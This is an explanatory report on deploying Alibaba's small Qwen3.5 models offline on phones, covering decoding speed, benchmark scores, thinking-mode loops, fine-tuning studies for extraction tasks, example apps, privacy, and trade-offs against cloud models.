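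On a recent iPhone, checking guessed tokens can add little time. *RVQ Position Aware Speculative Decoding for On Device Text to Speech* (2026) found that part of a speech model took only 5.3% longer to check 32 guessed tokens on an iPhone 17 Pro Max than to produce a single token, and ran 2.34 times as fast overall. However, that part is tiny. Each step takes 2 milliseconds, and in that time the phone can read at most 0.16 GB, less than a sixth of the 2B model's weights at 4 bits.

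Guessing ahead is harder with Qwen3.5 because the runtime can't simply delete rejected guesses from the Gated DeltaNet tables, just as it can't simply delete old reasoning. It has to go back to a saved copy or redo part of the work. Verma argues in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that guessing ahead "falls flat" on Qwen3.5 because of its mix of layers.

Multi-token prediction (MTP), which llama.cpp added on 16 May 2026, has sped up some models on PCs and slowed others. *MTP support merged into llama.cpp* (2026) reports that it raised the speed of Qwen3.6 27B, which has the same mix of layers as the small Qwen3.5 models, from 7.6 to 18.0 tokens per second on a PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip. The total time for a five-turn chat with about 28,500 tokens of context fell by only 22%, because MTP doesn't speed up prefill. A 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model gave mixed results. By contrast,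 *MTP Speculative Decoding Actually Works on MoE* reports that on a 16 GB graphics card, a mixture-of-experts model got faster but a dense 27B model slowed from 28.5 to 16.4 tokens per second. SpecPicks (2026) advises owners of Apple computers to test MTP on their own work first.

The 9B on the M5 MacBook Air offers some evidence that multi-token prediction can speed up the small models. Its publisher calls the technique the key to its speed but gives no result without it, so the best available comparison is the limit set by memory bandwidth. The M5's memory moves 153 GB per second and the weights take up 4.5 to 5 GB, so generating one token at a time would allow at most 30 to 34 tokens per second. The measured speed was 43.5, so multi-token prediction must have helped. For the 0.8B, the only report so far is the Hugging Face user's finding that the multi-token prediction module made it slower.

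Nobody seems to have measured Qwen3.5 with multi-token prediction on a phone, and many phone versions of the model lack the module it needs. On a phone, multi-token prediction would probably help the 4B model most, because that model is slow enough for the extra tokens to matter and leaves enough memory free on a 12 GB device for the module and the saved tables.

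## How well the models answer at these sizes

On hard multiple-choice questions, the 4B and 9B match much larger models from 2025, and independent testers have confirmed the 4B's scores. The 2B is clearly weaker, and the 0.8B often fails to finish an answer if it reasons first. The best-known scores come from full-size weights with thinking mode on and room for very long answers, so results on phones will probably be worse. Even the 4B and 9B are poor sources of facts.

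### Alibaba's scores

The table's scores for the 0.8B and 2B come from Qwen's card for those models, and the scores for the 4B and 9B come from its 4B card. The 0.8B and 2B had thinking mode on for these tests, and the 4B and 9B use it by default.

| Test | What the model has to do | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions from 14 subjects, with up to ten options each | 42.3 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
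| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level science questions, with four options each | 11.9 | 51.6 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 44.0 | 78.6 | 89.8 | 91.5 |
| BFCL-V4 | Pick the right software function and fill in its inputs | 25.3 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | 74.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 89.2 |

The 4B scores only slightly below the 9B except in tool use, where it is 16 points lower. On GPQA, the 2B scores 25 points below the 4B, and the 0.8B scores another 40 points below the 2B. Scores for reading text in images fall much less. The 2B is within a point of the 4B, and the 0.8B is ten points behind. This is probably because the image contains the text, whereas the knowledge needed to answer a science question has to come from the model's weights.

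The 0.8B model scored 11.9% on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score that low, so many of its responses must have contained no usable answer. If its usable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, it gave them for fewer than half of the questions. The score is therefore a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

Translation also gets worse quickly as the models get smaller. On WMT24++, which covers 55 languages, the scores from the largest model to the smallest are 72.6, 66.6, 45.8 and 27.2. The 0.8B is a weak translator despite its large multilingual vocabulary.

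The launch text's claim that the 9B is "closing the gap with much larger models" holds for some abilities. The 9B scored slightly higher on GPQA than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 13 times as many parameters. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 9B scored 65.6, compared with 82.7 for the OpenAI model.

The 2B trails Qwen3-4B, an older model only twice its size, by 7.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 14 on GPQA, and is ahead only on the two tests of tool use. The claim Grondin repeated, that the small models beat others four times their size, is therefore wrong for the 2B on most text tests.

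Alibaba also pitched the 4B as a base for agents. It scored 79.9 on TAU2-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations that require tools, about the same as the 9B. It scored 35.6 at operating a desktop computer and 17.6 on DeepPlanning, a test of long plans. The 4B is a reasonable base for agents that do short, well-defined jobs.

### Independent results

Artificial Analysis published *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) three days after the models' release. The company ran all four models with thinking mode on and scored them on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

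| Model | Intelligence Index | Gain over the similar Qwen3 model | Tokens written during the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 9 | 2.5 | 230 million |
| 2B | 16 | 3 | 390 million |
| 4B | 27 | 9 | 240 million |
| 9B | 32 | 15 | 260 million |

Falcon-H1R-7B, one of the best rival models under 10 billion parameters at the time, scored 16. The 4B scored well above that with about half the parameters. The two smallest models, which Alibaba recommends for phones, improved the least over the previous generation.

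The token counts are unusually high, and each token takes time and energy to generate on a phone. Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million tokens in the same tests, a quarter as many as the 2B.

Artificial Analysis also ran AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that penalises wrong answers. The 4B answered 12.8% correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 80%, meaning that it answered 80% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 13 right and 70 wrong, and declined to answer 17. Its published score is −57, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The 9B did hardly better, with 14.7% correct and a hallucination rate of 82%.

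A model can get 76% on GPQA and 13% here because GPQA gives four options, and the model can often reason its way to the right one. This test asks for obscure facts, which the model can't work out by reasoning.

The 4B model is also overconfident, so confident wording doesn't mean an answer is right. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on 200 MMLU-Pro questions and found an average gap of 47 percentage points with thinking off and 21 with it on.

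### The 45% figure for the 4B

One developer puts the 4B at about 45% on GPQA, far below the 76.2% Qwen reports. Other testers' results are close to Qwen's. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* (2026), which republishes data from Artificial Analysis, gives 77.1%, and *First-step Evaluation Report* gives 76.1% for a separate run. With 198 questions, chance could shift a score by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the developer's gap of about thirty points.

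Turning off thinking mode doesn't explain the gap. Without it, the 4B still gets 71.2%, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026).

However, a model with thinking off can still work through a problem in its visible answer, and accuracy seems to fall much further when it can't. In *General Decision Models*, the 4B scored 38.0% on MMLU-Pro with thinking off and 71.5% with thinking on, which took about 18 times as long. Qwen reports 55.3% for the smaller 2B on the same benchmark with thinking off. The 4B should not do worse than the 2B, so the test in *General Decision Models* probably asked for the answer alone, without any working.

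Other setups could also produce a figure near 45%. The base version of the 4B, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, gets 41.4% in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). The 2B gets 43.8% without thinking, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), so someone could have loaded it by mistake.

A short output limit is perhaps the most likely cause of the lower score on a phone. If 41% of the answers were cut off and marked wrong, Qwen's 76.2% would drop to 45%. In Shin's test, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off almost half of the 4B model's answers to much easier questions. The developer may well have measured 45%, but Qwen's figure is the better guide to what the model can do.

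### What thinking mode adds

Whether a model thinks before answering depends on the software as well as the model. According to Qwen's model cards, thinking is on by default only for the 4B and 9B, but according to Unsloth's guide, it is off by default for all four small models. *How to Turn Thinking Mode On or Off for Qwen3.5 Models*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that Ollama leaves thinking on, even for the 0.8B, unless the user adds an option to the command. If that is right, people who run the 0.8B in Ollama with its default settings get the mode that Qwen warns about.

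With Qwen3, users could turn thinking on or off by typing "/think" or "/nothink" in the chat. Qwen3.5 doesn't officially support this, so the app has to provide a switch.

Qwen tested the two smallest models both ways:

| Test | 0.8B, off | 0.8B, on | 2B, off | 2B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.7 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 66.5 |
| IFEval | 52.1 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| Counting objects (CountBench) | 68.6 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 91.4 |
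| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 79.1 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| Converting document pages (OmniDocBench) | 70.6 | 61.0 | 80.9 | 79.8 |

Thinking adds 11 to 13 points to the 0.8B and 2B models' scores on MMLU-Pro. It makes the 2B much better at following instructions but the 0.8B worse. It doesn't help either model read text, and the 0.8B loses almost ten points on documents. Thinking is best left off in both models when scanning a receipt or a letter.

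Thinking raises the 2B's Intelligence Index, an average over many tasks, from 14.7 to 16, a small gain for up to 390 million tokens. The 4B gains more, going from 22.6 to 27.1.

Thinking helps the 4B more on some tasks. With thinking off, it scored 33.3% on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, and 28.3% on AA-LCR, where the model answers questions about long documents. Qwen reports 59.2% and 57.0% with thinking on. These gains are large, though approximate because different people ran the tests with thinking on and off. *General Decision Models* reports a gain of only 3.5 points on SciFact, where the model judges whether evidence supports a scientific claim. With 200 questions, that could be chance.

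### Endless loops

Qwen's warning about thinking loops applies to both the 0.8B and the 2B. A loop can sustain itself because each repetition makes the same text more likely to come next. The runtime chooses tokens partly at random, so each repetition also has some chance of ending the loop. If that chance is 2%, about a third of loops continue after 50 repetitions, compared with about one in 200 if it is 10%. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice more random, can therefore help end loops.

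Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 for text tasks in thinking mode and suggests adjusting the presence penalty. A high penalty can make the model mix languages and answer slightly worse.

The best evidence on how much loops lower accuracy comes from an experiment by Takehi and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of the 0.8B model and asked it to improve the model's maths without training. In thinking mode, the original model had hit the token limit in 93% of its answers and solved 7.9% of MATH-500, a set of fairly hard maths problems. Astra traced the loops to two of the 24 layers and changed 131,072 weights in them, less than 0.02% of the model's total. The modified model hit the limit in 33.1% of its answers and solved 48.1% of the problems.

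Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and got a similar result with a different method. Claude changed only the model's output. One change had the same effect as raising the temperature. The others adjusted how readily the model writes "Wait", which often starts another round of checking, and how readily it writes the marker that ends its reasoning. Together, the changes raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%. The temperature change alone raised it to between 21% and 22%, so users who adjust only that setting can expect a much smaller improvement.

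So the 0.8B can solve about half of these problems, but it usually doesn't finish its answers. Most people download copies without this fix. In both experiments, the original model may have looped more than it would at Qwen's recommended settings, so the gain could be smaller in apps that use them.

The 4B can also loop. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), which tests reasoning in many languages, found that many of the model's long, repetitive stretches of reasoning were loops, and that it repeated itself most on the tasks where it did worst. Another small model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, kept its reasoning short on easy tasks, so small size alone doesn't have to cause loops.

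### A phone assistant or a starting point

The 0.8B's model card describes it as a model for prototyping and fine-tuning, which fits the scores better than the launch text's promotion of it for phones. With thinking off, the 0.8B follows IFEval's instructions only about half the time, and it does worse with thinking on. People who install it as a general assistant will probably be disappointed.

The two descriptions are compatible if developers first train the model for one job. *VisionPsy2*, an image model that Tether AI Research released in December 2026, shows how much this can achieve. Tether kept the 0.8B's design and trained the model to imitate the predictions of Qwen3.5 2B, then trained it further on its own answers. Local Model Watch's *VisionPsy2* (2026) relays these results from Tether's own tests:

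| Area | Qwen3.5 0.8B | VisionPsy2-850M | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and text in images | 70.1 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| Visual perception | 57.8 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 51.0 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Instructions and reliability | 62.7 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| Average of 26 tests | 59.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The new model answers without a thinking phase, and Tether trained it to avoid loops and broken output. It responds in under four seconds on a Samsung Galaxy S26+. All these figures are Tether's own, and one of Alibaba's larger models graded the free-form answers. Still, a gain of almost ten points suggests that the original 0.8B uses its weights poorly on images.

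### What changes on a phone

Most phone apps run the models under harder conditions than the ones behind the headline scores.

| Setting | Headline scores | Typical phone setup |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 16 | 4 to 8 |
| Thinking mode | On | Often off |
| Room for text | Up to 81,920 tokens of output for the hardest problems | Often a few thousand tokens for prompt and answer together |

Turning thinking off lowers Qwen's MMLU-Pro score for the 2B from 66.5% to 55.3%. Mirai's 4-bit version lost four points with thinking on, and a similar loss with thinking off would bring the score to about 51%. The 4B should lose less, because it loses little at 4 bits on most tests and turning thinking off lowers its GPQA score only from about 77% to 71%. Even at 4 bits with thinking off, it would do better than the 2B does at full precision with thinking on.

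The third setting matters most for long documents. The AA-LCR benchmark uses documents of around 100,000 tokens, and an 8 GB phone doesn't have room for a 16-bit cache for that many tokens alongside the 4B model, so it can't reproduce the 57.0% that Qwen reports for the 4B. The two smaller models would fit, but they score only 25.6% and 4.7%.

Telling the model to answer in a single word, as an app might do to save time or battery, may hurt its answers more than quantization does. The 38% result in *General Decision Models* suggests that the 4B needs to write out some working, either in thinking mode or in the answer itself. A short explanation before the conclusion takes a few seconds on a recent phone and probably helps with any multi-step question.

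### Rivals for the same devices

Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B are the closest general-purpose rivals. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) and *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) republish results from Artificial Analysis, which tested all four models in this table with thinking off.

| Model | Intelligence Index | GPQA Diamond | Coding index | Agentic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
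| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.6 | 71.2% | 13.7 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.8 | 54.9% | 6.4 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 14.7 | 43.8% | 4.9 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 12.1 | 40.5% | 8.3 | 12.2 |

The 4B is ahead on everything, most of all on agentic tasks, which involve using tools over several steps. The 2B matches the E4B overall but does worse on science questions, and it is the weakest of the four at coding.

Gemma's files are larger than the model names suggest. The E2B's download is about as large as a 4-bit Qwen3.5 4B, so the 4B offers more for the same storage. But the E2B needed little memory in Google's iPhone tests, so it could be the better fit for an older phone. Both small Gemma models can also process sound, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, and Qwen3.5 can't.

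The GPQA scores Google reports for its E4B (58.6%) and E2B (43.4%) are also lower than those Qwen reports for its 4B and 2B. As of December 2026, Qwen's 4B still looks like the stronger choice for text on a phone with enough memory.

The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller alternative to the 0.8B, also from Alibaba. The model was built by the team behind the MNN runtime and handles only text, in Chinese and English. Its 4-bit file is 173 MB, less than a third the size of a good 4-bit copy of the 0.8B, and its memory use peaks at 228 MB. The team tested models of different sizes on an iPad and chose the largest that stayed under 300 MB and generated at least 200 tokens per second.

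MNN-Pocket scores 73.2% on IFEval, compared with 52.1% for Qwen3.5 0.8B without thinking. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, MNN-Pocket scores 44.0% and the 0.8B scores 48.5%. These comparisons are indirect because the 0.8B's scores come from Qwen, while the MNN team tested the older Qwen3-0.6B. MNN-Pocket is still probably the better choice for short commands in those two languages because its lead on IFEval is so large. It keeps nearly all of its accuracy at 4 bits, averaging 49.6 across 11 tests, compared with 50.0 at 16 bits.

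The MNN team's results also support fine-tuning a small model when there are enough examples of one narrow task. The team trained several small models to extract opinions from Chinese cosmetics reviews. MNN-Pocket scored 80.2, slightly ahead of Qwen3-1.7B at 78.6, with less than a fifth of the parameters.

### No newer small Qwen models

As of early December 2026, the Qwen team does not appear to have released a successor with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6* lists open models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* lists open models with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion. Users also can't turn off thinking in the open Qwen3.8 models, which would be a drawback on a phone.

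Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) reports the latest release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which came out on 4 December. The model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token but has about 56 billion in total, including a large lookup table. At 4 bits, all those parameters would take up roughly 30 GB. Of these newer models, Qwen3.6 27B runs on phones in PrismML's 1-bit version.

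The Intelligence Index can't show how far the newer models have moved ahead, because Artificial Analysis has rebuilt it with harder tests since March. Qwen3.5 4B's score of 27 from March therefore isn't comparable with the 25 for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Local Model Watch reports from a forum comment. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 2B (Reasoning)* now shows no score for the 2B.

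## What people use the models for offline

The best-tested use of the small Qwen3.5 models is extracting fixed fields from text, such as the time and place of an appointment from a message. The 0.8B model gets almost none of these fields right as released, but after training on a few thousand examples it can beat a cloud model given only five. Many of the more ambitious uses suggested at launch had not yet been tested.

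### Proposed uses

In its article on the launch, VentureBeat suggested that the models could fill in forms, organise files, operate apps through the screen, extract data from documents and summarise videos of up to 60 seconds. It also quoted a user who called the 4B model a "game changer" for mobile developers who need software that reads screens. The article gives no success rate for these tasks on a phone.

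VentureBeat warns that the models write new code better than they debug complicated existing systems, so programmers can more sensibly use them for short, self-contained functions. Its suggestion of giving the models up to 400,000 lines of code in a context of one million tokens is unrealistic, because that allows 2.5 tokens per line and a line usually needs around ten. At ten tokens per line, the 262,144 tokens in Qwen's model cards would hold about 26,000 lines, and an 8 GB laptop has memory for far fewer.

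Form filling and file management take several steps, and an early mistake can ruin all the later ones. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time. VentureBeat therefore advises businesses to choose tasks whose results a program can check.

A finished app doesn't prove that the model does its job well. APEX LEARN used the 4B model in its BECoach app without first training it for coaching, and its page reports no test of the advice.

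### Fine-tuning for one narrow task

Most developers fine-tune these models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For one table of weights $W$, the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table with $r$ columns, $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A table of 2,560 by 2,560 has 6.6 million weights. With $r$ = 16, the addition has only 81,920 numbers to train, or 1.25% as many. The developer can then add the product to the original weights and quantize the result, so the finished model is no larger or slower than before.

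*Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this process for Android phones. The system fine-tunes, quantizes and tests a model, then has Claude Sonnet 5 choose what to change next, such as the training settings or the examples. It undoes any change that lowers the score. The table shows the three tasks where a 4-bit Qwen3.5 model did best. The cloud score is the better of the scores from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, with reasoning off and at most five examples in the prompt.

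| Task | Model | As released | Fine-tuned | Best cloud score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find medical terms in text | 0.8B | 0.000 | 0.830 | 0.606 |
| Turn text into a calendar entry | 0.8B | 0.036 | 0.811 | 0.669 |
| Call software functions | 4B | 0.818 | 0.852 | 0.896 |

The medical score is an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the extracted items are right) with recall (how many of the right items the model found):

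$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The 0.8B model trained on thousands of examples from the same collection as the test, so it learned exactly where the annotators start and end each term and what format they expect. Claude had to infer those conventions from five examples. The 0.8B doesn't have more medical knowledge than Claude, but its training is still an advantage for an app that needs one fixed format.

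The first round of ordinary fine-tuning raised the medical score from zero to 0.705, and the automated search added the rest of the gain. The search took 8.6 hours on one graphics card, while a second card ran a model that writes extra training examples. It also cost $2.62 in Claude fees. A developer with suitable examples could get most of the benefit without the search.

Li and colleagues also measured the speed of each model on four phones. For the medical task, they looked for the most accurate model that could process a 256-token prompt and write a 48-token answer within a time limit. With a four-second limit, a OnePlus 15 and a Galaxy S23 could run the 2B at 8 bits, which scored 0.859, and the older OnePlus 8 Pro could run the 0.8B. With a one-second limit, the OnePlus 15 could still run the 0.8B, but the Galaxy needed a smaller model from another family, which scored 0.744. A Redmi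 9A, a budget phone, took ten seconds even with its fastest option. An app for many kinds of phone may therefore need several models.

Fine-tuning also seems to make the 0.8B less sensitive to how it is quantized. On a test with 151 categories of user request, the model scored 0.372 with llama.cpp's 4-bit format and 0.303 with MNN's default one before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.864 and 0.850, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

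A study of payment data found similar gains from fine-tuning. Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can You Go?*, trained the models to split the abbreviated text on card transactions into ten fields, including the merchant's name, city and phone number. Mastercard, where several of the researchers work, already uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for this. These are the results with a prompt that lists the ten required field names:

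| Model | Untrained: correct field names | Untrained: F1 | Fine-tuned: F1 | Fine-tuned: records with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 100% | 2.5% | 94.6% | 87.3% |
| 2B | 75.2% | 48.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| 4B | 68.1% | 65.4% | 96.2% | 90.2% |

The untrained 0.8B always produced the right format, but its content was almost always wrong, perhaps because it returned an empty list of fields. A program that checks only the format would have accepted all its answers. With another prompt that didn't list the ten names the software expected, the untrained 2B always wrote valid JSON, a standard text format for labelled data, but never with those names.

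After training, the 0.8B model was less than two points behind the 4B on F1. The existing Llama model scored 96.95%. Even the 4B made at least one mistake in about one record in ten, which matters if nobody reviews the records. Huang and colleagues ran unquantized models on a desktop workstation and chose the checkpoint that scored best on the test itself, so a phone version would probably do slightly worse.

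### From a photographed receipt to checked fields

An expenses app on a phone could use the 2B model to get the shop, date, items and total from a photo of a receipt. The app can either give the photo straight to the model or first extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) compared the two approaches using older Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. On non-disclosure agreements, using the free OCR program Tesseract followed by a text model was more accurate than having a model read the images, and it used less than half the energy per page. On another set of documents, having a model read the images worked better.

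OCR helps with receipts because the app keeps the text and can check whether each value the model returns appears in it. iunera's *Best Qwen Model for Receipt Extraction (0.8B vs 3B)* describes such a pipeline, with Qwen running on a computer's CPU through llama.cpp. The 0.8B model often left out the date or tax and invented values. The 2B gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, while the 3B tended to add unnecessary explanations. The consultancy published no scores and didn't say which generation of Qwen it used. Qwen3.5 has 0.8B and 2B models but no 3B, so the comparison probably mixes generations.

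The app's prompt should name every field and say what to write when one is missing. Ionio-ai's *Qwen3.5 0.8B Ecommerce Extraction LoRA*, an adapter for shopping requests, requires exactly four fields and fills any missing one with the special value "null". iunera's model instead wrote "not present in receipt" in the date field, which software expecting a date may reject. The runtime can also enforce the format by blocking any token that would break it, but the values can still be wrong.

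Asking for the JSON on a single line avoids generating tokens for line breaks and indentation. With 500 tokens of receipt text and a 300-token result, the 2B model would take about 15 seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro at the speeds measured with LiteRT-LM.

The app then checks the result. Here is how iunera's published sample would do:

| Check | Values in the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it valid JSON? | Yes | Pass |
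| Do the subtotal and tax add up to the total? | 490.64 + 0.00 = 490.64 | Pass |
| Do the items add up to the subtotal? | 445.64, but the subtotal is 490.64 | Fail |
| Is there a valid date? | None | Ask the user |

The item prices add up to 45.00 too little. One line is for two packets of sweets, but counting its price twice gives 506.59, which doesn't match either. The model may have missed an item or misread a price, or the receipt itself may be inconsistent. The app can't determine which, but it can send the receipt back to the model with the reason for the failure, and show the receipt to the user if the second attempt also fails.

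Arithmetic can't catch errors in names. In the same sample, the letters "st" are missing from four words, so "Street" appears as "reet" and "Pasta" as "Paa". If the OCR software dropped them, checking the result against the OCR text wouldn't help, because both would contain the same mistake. The user would have to compare the names with the photo.

Fine-tuning reduces the number of errors that reach these checks. In results on FriendliAI, a receipt adapter for the 4B raised the field score from 42.5% to 89.2% after training on only 140 receipts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 84.2% with an optimised prompt. Each published score matches a whole number of fields out of 240, which suggests that the test covered four fields on each of 60 receipts. If so, the adapter got just 12 more fields right than GPT-4o mini. If the adapter's errors were spread evenly and independently, about 63% of receipts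 would have all four fields right, so the checks are still necessary.

Archives have a similar problem with old inventory cards. *From Pixels to Structure* (Basu Bir, Christlein and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small image models, none of them from Qwen3.5, on cards and forms from three German university collections. The models had to follow a fixed format and return an empty value for anything illegible. Three of them, including the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produced valid JSON 95% to 100% of the time, so most of their errors must have been in the content.

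### A word game that asked less and less of its model

*Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes how Oliveira, working alone, spent five days adding a language model to Palabrita, a word-guessing game for Android. The finished game uses Google's Gemma 4 E2B or the older Qwen3 0.6B, not Qwen3.5. Oliveira measured performance on a Pixel 7 Pro.

At first, the model had to choose a word, give its category and difficulty, and write five hints, all in JSON. It often wrapped the JSON in extra formatting or translated the field names into Portuguese. In 30–50% of early attempts, the word had the wrong number of letters. Counting letters is hard for language models because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters. Stricter prompts with examples cut the failure rate to 10–15%, which was still too high for a game.

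Oliveira therefore gave the model less to do. If each field has an 85% chance of being correct, all seven fields are correct only 32% of the time, but two fields are both correct 72% of the time. In the final version, the word comes from a prepared list and the model writes three short hints about it. This eliminated words of the wrong length and cut the time per puzzle from 15–30 seconds to one or two. If the model produces no usable hints, the game shows generic ones so people can still play.

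The model also began repeating itself after several puzzles in the same conversation, so the game starts a new conversation after every five puzzles. Telling the model why its last answer failed worked better than just asking again. The failure rates are one developer's estimates, but the approach should suit the 0.8B and 2B models too. For example, an app could let the model word a reminder while ordinary code calculates the date.

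### A psychiatric app without published accuracy

In *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) describe a phone app they built that suggests possible diagnoses from a conversation between a psychiatrist and a patient. "Zero-egress" means that no patient data leaves the device. They argue that soldiers and prisoners, for instance, may avoid treatment if they fear that others will see their records.

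The app combines fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2, which is three generations older than Qwen3.5. Each model suggests a diagnosis, and the app compares their answers and checks the symptoms against the standard criteria. Together, the models need about 5.7 GB, which is nearly the most that developers have found one app can use on a current iPhone.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy is "comparable to its server-side predecessor", but the paper contains no accuracy figures. The researchers trained the models on about 333 simulated conversations and kept 84 for testing, but did not report the test results. Agreement between the models is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, because all three were trained on the same conversations and could make the same mistakes.

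The only speed figures come from a screen recording on an unidentified phone. The smallest Gemma model took 7.5 to 8 seconds to start replying, compared with 2.5 to 3 seconds for the cloud. The full three-model process would probably take longer. The app shows that developers can package such a system for a phone, but not that clinicians should rely on it.

### Describing scenes on a Galaxy A55

In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe surroundings for people with low vision, starting from SmolVLM2-500M, an image model unrelated to Qwen. They had a larger model write descriptions of 9,646 videos for training, with instructions to mention hazards first and give directions and distances. They then rewarded their own model for doing the same.

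The finished model takes up 442 MB and runs offline on a Samsung Galaxy A55, a mid-range phone with 8 GB of memory. It takes 27.1 seconds to process each image, including 25.1 seconds before it produces the first word. Someone walking at normal speed would cover about 38 metres in those 27 seconds, so a warning could come long after they had reached the hazard. The software used only the phone's main processor. A Mac with graphics acceleration took 2.4 seconds, and the Qwen3.5-based VisionPsy2 responds in under four seconds on a much newer Samsung phone, so the delay is avoidable.

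The content of the descriptions is a bigger problem. All of them gave distances, but the model had learned these from another model's visual guesses, not measurements. An AI judge rated the descriptions 2.4 out of 10 for accuracy, up from 1.1 before training. Only 5% mentioned steps or other changes in level, partly because stairs were rare in the training videos.

Twenty people rated the system 4.1 out of 5 on average from five demonstration videos, but all twenty were sighted. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own. For Qwen3.5 too, reading out a sign or label while the user stands still would be a safer first use than guiding someone along a street.

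### What offline use protects

If the app, the model and the data all stay on the phone, no AI company receives the prompt. This also answers a concern that VentureBeat raised about using a model from a Chinese company, because a local copy of Qwen3.5 doesn't need to send anything to Alibaba, which trained it.

This protection depends on the whole app. Clinicians using the psychiatric app can also choose a cloud mode or a mode that sends requests to OpenAI in the settings. A label below each reply shows whether it came from the cloud or the phone, but by then a cloud request has already left the device. An app for very sensitive data would be safer without a cloud mode.

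A local model can still expose private information when it uses online tools. If someone asks about a symptom and the model searches the web, the search company receives the query, which may reveal the illness. A calendar tool may send an appointment to an online account. An app can limit this by showing the user exactly what it will send and asking for permission first. Local processing also doesn't protect saved conversations from someone who can unlock the phone.

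Offline use has no fee per query, though the saving can be small. Oliveira estimated that cloud hints for 100,000 daily players would cost hundreds of dollars a day. If each player solved one puzzle, with 200 tokens of instructions and 60 tokens of hints, the total would be $280 a day at the highest prices in the paper and about $4.40 at the lowest. Battery drain for the user and extra work for the developer could easily outweigh a saving that small.

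A local model also keeps working without a network and after its maker shuts down a cloud service, but the maker can't correct or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. In the psychiatric app, the weights change only when the user updates the app, which sends no usage data or crash reports. That is good for privacy, but the developers would learn about a dangerous pattern of wrong answers only if someone told them.

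The weights also contain no information from after training. The psychiatric app offers to summarise "the latest NICE guidelines" (NICE issues clinical guidance in England), but offline it can't detect whether that guidance has changed unless someone gives it the new document.

### When a cloud model is the better choice

A cloud model is usually better when the developer has no examples for training. On calendar entries, Claude scored 0.514 without examples, while the 0.8B model scored 0.036 without fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning, the 4B model scored below both cloud models at calling software functions, probably because its makers had already trained it heavily for that task, leaving little for fine-tuning to improve.

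Some narrow tasks need more than the smallest models. Li and colleagues needed the older Qwen3-4B at 8 bits, a file of about 4.1 GB, to match Claude at sorting user requests into 151 categories. A 258 MB model from another family scored 0.884, compared with Claude's 0.933. That could be enough for suggesting a menu item, but a mistake matters more if the app acts on the choice without asking.

The cloud is also the safer choice for current facts, very long documents, hard reasoning and jobs with many dependent steps, if the user is willing to send the data. When the data is sensitive or there is no network, a local model makes most sense for narrow tasks whose answers a program or the user can check. An app can also try the local model first and offer the cloud only when a check fails. It should ask before each upload, because the receipt or message the local model couldn't handle may be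 one the user doesn't want to share.
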